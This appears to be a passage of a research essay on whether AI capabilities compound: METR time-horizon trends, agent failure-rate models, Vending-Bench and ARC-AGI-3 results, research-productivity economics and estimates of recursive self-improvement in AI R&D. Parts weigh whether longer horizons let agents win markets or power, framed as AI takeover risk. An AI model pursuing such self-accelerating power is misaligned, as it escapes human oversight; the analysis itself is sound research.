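GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in METR's original estimates, and GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, using a larger set of tasks. (METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had made recent horizons too long, so the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer than that.)

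These rates lead to very different horizons within a few years. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, 8-fold if they double every four months and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would need seven doublings to reach 2,048 hours, or about one working year. If the trend continued, that would take about four years at the slowest rate and 20 months at the fastest.

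Nobody can currently check whether time horizons are still growing. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The series ended with that model, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the best agents. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as "nearly saturated". The longest tasks take about 30 hours. If an agent completes most of them, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent where there is hardly any data, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The lack of reliable figures for the newest models is therefore not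 evidence that horizons have stopped growing.

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal multiples of task length mean equal progress. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard. An agent therefore needed much less improvement to get from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why equal multiples should mean equal progress for tasks longer than today's either. Their own estimates of each AI's ability, once rescaled, almost matched the points on METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better record of general skill at software than of task length. That raises again the problem that the same progress can be steady on one scale and exponential on another.

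### Do agents have a half-life?

AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This simple exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve.

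People's results did not fit a constant failure rate. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate predicts that they would complete 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks. They completed over 20 per cent. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25 per cent, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.)

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table gives the success rates these values imply for a worker with a given 50 per cent horizon.

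| Task length compared with horizon | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Success rates can fall more slowly with task length than the same constant failure rate on every task would predict, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance for a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks, although its failure rate never changes within a task. If every task had a 50 per cent chance per hour, it would complete only 25 per cent of two-hour tasks. So the pattern does not by itself show that humans, and to a lesser extent agents, get better at avoiding or repairing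 mistakes as they go along.

Tasks differ a lot in how reliably an agent completes them. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. A two-hour horizon therefore largely means that the agent can do some two-hour tasks and can't do others, rather than that it works well for two hours and then starts to fail. Letting it retry a task it has failed often won't help.

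*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that time-horizon curves like METR's cannot show that failure rates fall within tasks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can always produce the same curve. Zhao then uses repeated runs to separate falling failure rates from differences in task difficulty, and finds no evidence that the rates fall. For the five best models in an older METR dataset, the estimates suggest that they don't fall. The paper is a preprint, AI assistants did much of its mathematics, and the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The same result could also arise if a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need for it. Deciding between these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues could do with their artificial task.

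Long tasks might also not be chains of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating the time a task takes as the strength of an opponent. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of success is its 50 per cent horizon divided by the sum of that horizon and the task's length. Doubling the horizon is worth 120 Elo points. This version predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, as it roughly was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59). Assuming a constant failure rate instead gives about a third, which is also within the margin of error.

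The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be reliable. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, its 99 per cent horizon is 104 seconds with a constant failure rate, 73 seconds on the Bradley-Terry curve and 6 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

### A year of running a shop

Vending-Bench 2, the single-player version of Andon Labs' vending contest, comes closer to measuring strategic returns because the agent's score is its bank balance at the end of a simulated year. During that year, suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Anthropic considers a small vending business a good preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

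Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, or 18 per cent of that. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that today's agents are far below what is possible. If scores stopped rising at $15,000 while the agents kept getting better at other things, a sceptic could fairly cite that as evidence of diminishing returns.

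Every agent in the test runs its machine for the same simulated year, so the ones that earn more do so by making better decisions rather than by running longer.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions to test whether an agent can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model in September 2026. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

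| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Other limits help explain why both columns look like diminishing returns to thinking from medium effort upwards. Astra had almost no room to improve in the right-hand column. It had plenty in the left-hand column, but was held back largely by its memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

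OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its own set-up, with similar features, let GPT-5.6 Sol finish a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and now publishes both results. Each harness is reasonable for its purpose, but some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, which greatly exaggerates the improvement between models.

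The same problem affects time horizons, because METR picks suitable software for each model before testing it. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better software rather than from more intelligent models. Someone who fears an AI takeover can still reasonably count all of the growth, since a real agent would also use good software.

### From longer tasks to power

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than relying on a test. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. An agent with an 8-hour horizon for software might have a horizon of only minutes for negotiation.

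An opponent also changes the calculation, because it can look for the steps where the agent is most likely to make a mistake. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent reliable on ordinary steps but only 90 per cent reliable when someone tries to deceive it. It has an even chance of completing 693 ordinary steps without a mistake. If an opponent tries to deceive it ten times, its chance of avoiding a mistake on those ten steps alone is 35 per cent.

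Long tasks may also be expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated from a METR chart of 2025 models that OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of human work at its most economical task length, but $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where half its attempts failed. Each attempt at a 1.5-hour task cost $525, so each success cost $1,050, compared with $180 for a human engineer at about $120 per hour. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high. ARC-AGI-3 also provides a counterexample, in which Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost less than its 62.7 per cent run (about $19,000 compared with about $26,000).

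Completing a longer task may not be worth more, even if it costs little. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* notes that a naive reading of METR's chart implies a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, and finds this implausible. That reading can understate or overstate the value of longer tasks. Three quarters of a working jet engine is worth little more than scrap, so an agent that can finish the last quarter gains nearly the whole value. But a report that takes a month isn't worth 20 times as much as one that takes a day if nobody acts on either.

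People who expect high strategic returns can reply that most strategic projects are long chains of ordinary tasks. To take over a market, a company has to write software, draft contracts, hire staff and keep accounts, and an agent doesn't need to be a genius to do all of this reliably. Projects that can be divided up may not even require a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Thousands of copies of an AI agent could do the same, so for such projects the horizon understates what AI can achieve.

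The answer depends on whether someone catches the agent's mistakes. A task of 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, succeeds only 37 per cent of the time if every mistake is fatal. If the agent catches nine out of ten mistakes in time, the success rate rises to 90 per cent. Catching mistakes is easy in programming, where faulty code often fails within seconds, and often feasible in AI research, where an experiment may take days. It is much harder when a company chooses a partner or a government chooses an ally, because the mistake may not show for years.

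A 16-hour horizon on METR's chart means an agent can do work that takes a person two working days. It doesn't mean the agent can foresee the consequences of a decision two years ahead, so the chart is compatible with Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI will make far better engineers but only slightly better chief executives. If winning a market or a war depends mainly on logistics, software and paperwork, longer horizons will bring it within reach of AI agents, but they may help much less if it depends on a few judgements about what rivals will do.

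## Is scientific progress getting more expensive?

In most fields that economists have measured, steady progress takes many times more researchers than it did several decades ago. If the same is true of AI research, the reinvestment link is weaker. But these studies track what happened when society hired more researchers of roughly constant ability, so they are only indirect evidence about what a much more capable researcher could do.

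### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement in something, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Many economic models assume it stays constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at 2 per cent a year forever.

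The best-known test is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the effective number of semiconductor researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, to 630 per cent. It stayed at about 35 per cent, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years.

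The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Other reasonable definitions give factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a factor of 352, but that is misleading, because Intel did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and its budget grew with the company.

Companies report what they spend on research, so Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of such people the money could have hired. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent every year while wages also grow by 2 per cent. After 35 years the same 1,000 people cost twice as much, so progress per dollar has halved even though progress per researcher hasn't changed. Dividing by wages removes this false decline.

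Under this conversion, money spent on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers, and someone who earns twice the average counts as two people. If a field expands by hiring less talented people at lower pay, each of them counts for less, which is sensible as long as pay reflects ability. But a scientist who has a hundred times as many good ideas as her colleagues counts as only two people if she earns twice as much as they do.

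### Crops, medicine and firms

The working paper finds falling research productivity almost everywhere. The table shows how much research effort and research productivity changed over each period.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
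| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |
| Firms' sales growth | three decades | × 3.8 | ÷ 9.2 |

Cotton is the exception only when research on pesticides and herbicides is included. The number of new drugs per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered. By 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level.

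Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. Bloom and colleagues couldn't get research spending for each disease, so they counted publications instead, and their measure of productivity would fall if scientists began to publish more papers for the same amount of work. When they counted all cancer publications instead of only clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. The company data cover only publicly traded companies, in decades when their sales grew. Companies often grow fastest when they are young, so part of the decline in their research productivity may be due to ageing.

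Chips also improved far more than the economy did, so the two declines are hard to compare directly. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculate β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each one per cent improvement in the technology. For chips, β is 7 / 35 = 0.2, the lowest of any field in which they found a decline, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. Their model implies that a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make a technology 10^(1/β) times as good as it would otherwise be. That increase would make the economy about twice as productive and, if physics allowed it, chips 100,000 times as dense.

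Falling research productivity is compatible with compounding returns. Suppose better chips could do the research themselves, and doubling their density doubled the research effort. With a β of 0.2, research productivity would fall by only 13 per cent at each doubling and growth would accelerate, while with a β of 3.4 it would fall by about 90 per cent and growth would slow down. The dividing line is a β of 1. For self-improving AI, the relevant β is the one for AI research itself, which can't be obtained from any of these fields.

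### Is a constant percentage the right benchmark?

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the standard. Counting the transistors added each year gives a very different result. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies both the number of transistors on a chip and the number added each year by about 3 million. With 18 times as many researchers, that is about 165,000 times as many new transistors per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

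The objection to measuring progress in percentage improvements doesn't apply to medicine, where "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts new drugs and years of life saved instead. Output per unit of research still fell. For cancer, each published clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one year in 2006.

### Harder to find, or harder to use?

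Nearly all of the 41-fold decline in research productivity for the US economy comes from the 23-fold rise in research, since growth fell by less than half. Anything else that kept growth from rising, such as regulation or weak competition, would therefore look like falling research productivity.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. It measured ideas by patents, which it linked to Census records on all private-sector US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose overall. They fell among publicly traded firms, the group that Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those firms' breakthrough patents per dollar rose. A firm that doubled its research spending got about 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 39 per cent more towards the end (elasticities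 of 0.26 and 0.48). So there are diminishing returns to research within a firm, but they have become less severe.

Fort and colleagues also found that patents predicted a firm's growth in sales per worker as well in later years as in earlier ones. The part of growth that patents don't explain declined, particularly after 2002.

This seriously challenges the usual reading of the Bloom results, but it depends on patents being a good measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues concede that the ideas firms don't patent may matter more for growth, and may be getting harder to find. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, ideas would have become less useful to the economy even though each firm finds as many as before.

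The disagreement matters for AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the institute where Goldschlag works, points out that a large supply of artificial researchers is what growth needs if Bloom and colleagues are right. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle is elsewhere. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that it lies in markets, which have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. If so, a brilliant AI researcher would produce more inventions for companies that already struggle to sell the ones they have.

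### Are discoveries less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in citations instead of economic growth. Their CD index measures whether a paper or patent replaces the work it builds on:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 8 later works cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 10 cite only the references, the score is (8 − 2) / 20 = 0.3. Scores range from −1, for a paper that only reinforces earlier work, to 1, for one that makes earlier work irrelevant.

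Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 five years after publication. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which built on an existing theorem to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22. Both papers were part of Nobel-winning work, so a low score doesn't mean that research is unimportant, and a falling average wouldn't by itself show that progress costs more.

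Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works per year hardly changed, even though the volume of research grew substantially.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to works with no recorded references. For these, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives them a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score out of two of the original charts. When Holst and colleagues removed these works from the data, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents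 for 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. In their view, the curve mainly reflects better recording of references in the databases.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, concede the plotting error but reject the conclusion. They say the papers in that check came from a second database, a fifth of which consisted of editorials, obituaries, books and other non-research items. Their own database included 48 of those papers and had correct references for 45. When they ran Holst's regression, which controls for missing references, on the original data, disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents.

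Both sides have a point. The decline for papers remains after the adjustment, but 0.082 is small compared with the raw declines of 0.36 and 0.48. The comparison is rough, because the regression also adjusts for changing citation habits. Children's books in the second database can't explain why the raw decline nearly vanished in the first database when Holst and colleagues dropped the perfect scores. Whether to drop those scores is a judgement call, because some pioneering papers really do cite nothing.

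*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) inventories 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the original paper. Many of the studies use the same kind of index, so they could share its flaws, but some use no citations at all. One of these, based on the text of US patents, found that the patents' disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Among the exceptions, disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, and a study of papers from 1995 to 2015 found only noise after statistical controls. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

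### More researchers or better ones?

If improving chips at the old rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, then 18 people of ordinary ability now achieve what one did then. One person of extraordinary ability might still achieve a lot, because, as Tadepalli's example of first-year students and Alec Radford suggests, there may be discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make. What the decline in output per researcher implies for a much abler researcher depends on which of several possible causes is responsible.

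Perhaps scientists made the easiest discoveries first. If the remaining ones need subtler reasoning, ability becomes more valuable over time, much as the stronger models' lead grew in the harder card games. If they need larger clinical trials or more expensive machines, even a genius has to wait for the results. Cancer research doesn't fit a pattern of steady depletion, because the years of life saved per trial rose until the mid-1980s before they fell. Park and colleagues also doubt this explanation because they think very different fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at similar rates, but their argument relies on the disputed index.

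The burden of knowledge is another possible explanation. The economist Ben Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, and argued that people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Someone who starts at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a quarter of her career, which is far too little to explain a 41-fold decline, so narrower specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating teams would have to account for most of it. An AI system could avoid much of this burden, because it can absorb far more literature than a person can read, and its developers can copy what it has learned. Its advantage would then come from memory and copying, and could be large even if the system reasoned no better than a good scientist.

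Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Suppose output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so that doubling them adds 41 per cent. The 23-fold rise in American research effort then counts as a 4.8-fold rise, and the fall in productivity shrinks from a factor of 41 to about 8.5. Bloom and colleagues regard an adjustment this large as extreme, and it still leaves a large decline. To the extent that duplication is the problem, one researcher who can do the work of ten is worth more than ten researchers, because she doesn't duplicate her own work. Ten copies of the same AI model might do worse than ten people if the copies all have the same idea first.

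The added researchers may be less able. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which measured productivity falls temporarily while a growing share of the workforce moves into research. Weighting researchers by their pay should correct for some of this, but only if pay reflects differences in talent. If it doesn't, part of the apparent decline is evidence that ability matters a great deal.

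If institutions are the cause, the implication is the opposite. Studies in the inventory attribute the rising cost to peer reviewers who reject unorthodox work and to firms that deliberately hold back disruptive inventions. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be shifting to "defensive" research that protects their market position. Greater ability helps a researcher little if the better drug goes to the same regulator, or the better product goes to a company that doesn't want to replace its old one.

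More data of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right, because the number of researchers, the length of their training and the difficulty of the problems all rose together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that the literature has at least five measures of research productivity, which don't move together. To isolate the value of ability, economists would need to compare researchers of different ability who worked on the same problems at the same time, with similar equipment.

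## Does AI research done by AI speed itself up?

AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them, but the best available estimate suggests that this does not yet make AI progress accelerate by itself. That would happen only if each software improvement added enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Outsiders lack the data to say how far away that point is.

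### When does progress accelerate?

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let S be research input, the effective number of researchers. Economists usually assume that

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

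As long as humans do the research, research input S rises only when the company hires. If S grows at a steady rate, software efficiency A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the feedback parameter r, the number of times A doubles each time S doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling A lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

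growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant k. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
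| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |

If r stayed at 1.3, infinitely many doublings would take less than seven years. An infinite number is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and a lot depends on how far efficiency has risen by then.

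A low r does not rule out a large burst of progress either. Suppose human researchers triple software efficiency every year, r is 0.7, and AI then multiplies the research workforce by ten overnight. Progress is ten times as fast at first and slows to its old pace once efficiency has risen about 215-fold. Efficiency reaches that level in just under two years, compared with almost five at the old pace. The actual increase in the workforce could be far larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

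### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. It gives a single figure for chess and, for each of the other four, a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the paper's model is right.

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish engine) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.7 |
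| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true) | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.1 |

Chess has the best data, and its r is below 1. SAT solvers are the only field whose whole range is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges again include values on both sides of 1, and they warn that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. In the table's example with an r of 1.3, the same speed-up takes six years, so the timing is very sensitive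 to r and to the starting pace.

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear, because adding more agents to a problem brings more loss and repetition, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation. But human teams also repeat each other's work, so historical estimates of r already include some of this loss. The objection lowers r only if copies of an AI model duplicate more work than people do, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

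Progress could also accelerate with an r below 1. Like the figures for other sciences, the historical estimates reflect growth in the number of researchers, not in their ability. If better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, research input grows faster than A. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. The result depends on tasks being automated fast enough, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

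### The compute bottleneck

The derivation assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a developer can't quickly get more chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep raising output, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the available computing power limits output no matter how many researchers are added.

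Suppose that computing power and researchers matter equally at the start, and that the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, effective research effort rises 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and adding even more researchers could not raise it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly records of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From these changes they estimated a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes.

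They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grew, experiments close to their scale needed more computing power, so the price of each one rose faster than wages. On this measure σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better software wouldn't allow more experiments, because it makes the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion.

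Random error doesn't explain this conflict. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the ranges two standard errors either side of the estimates, 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, don't overlap. The estimates differ because the two models assume different things about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider this question unresolved, since small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

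The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the ratio were constant, but they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

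Training time is another limit. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, about as long as the tenth doubling takes with an r of 1.3. To stay on that path, a developer would have to improve existing models between training runs or make the runs much shorter.

### What the companies measure

Almost all the direct evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls their disclosures patchy and voluntary.

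The table lists figures from 2026, of which Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
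| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up that Anthropic staff reported from Claude | about 4-fold | Anthropic |
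| Daily AI spending per OpenAI researcher (median) | almost nothing in February, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Gain in productivity that technical workers reported | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |

The index rose very quickly, but it measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35 per cent faster. Claude probably speeds up much of the rest too, since it at least collaborates on over 90 per cent of the work. But it is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

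OpenAI's spending figure measures an input to research. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced the chart, guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably found it useful, but the chart doesn't show how many more discoveries they made.

The fourfold speed-up would be the most relevant number if it were reliable. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes it and guesses, with low confidence, that the figure is about 1.55-fold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also doubts that such surveys give well-calibrated answers. An earlier trial by METR researchers found that AI tools had made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025.

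### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine these pieces into a condition for today's partly automated research. Progress in software accelerates by itself if

r × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software) > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate, from the relationship between training compute and index scores, that multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. The condition is then met if one more point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

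To see how close Anthropic is to meeting the condition, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up gives only 3 per cent per point. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would have required about a twelvefold speed-up.

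This conclusion assumes that r is 1, which may be wrong. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold drops to 8 per cent and the fourfold speed-up would just pass it. If r is 0.83, the value for chess, the threshold rises to 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues got their r by dividing one growth rate by another, and Erdil and colleagues warn that this method probably overstates r substantially for chess. Redwood's guess would fall below the threshold with any of these values.

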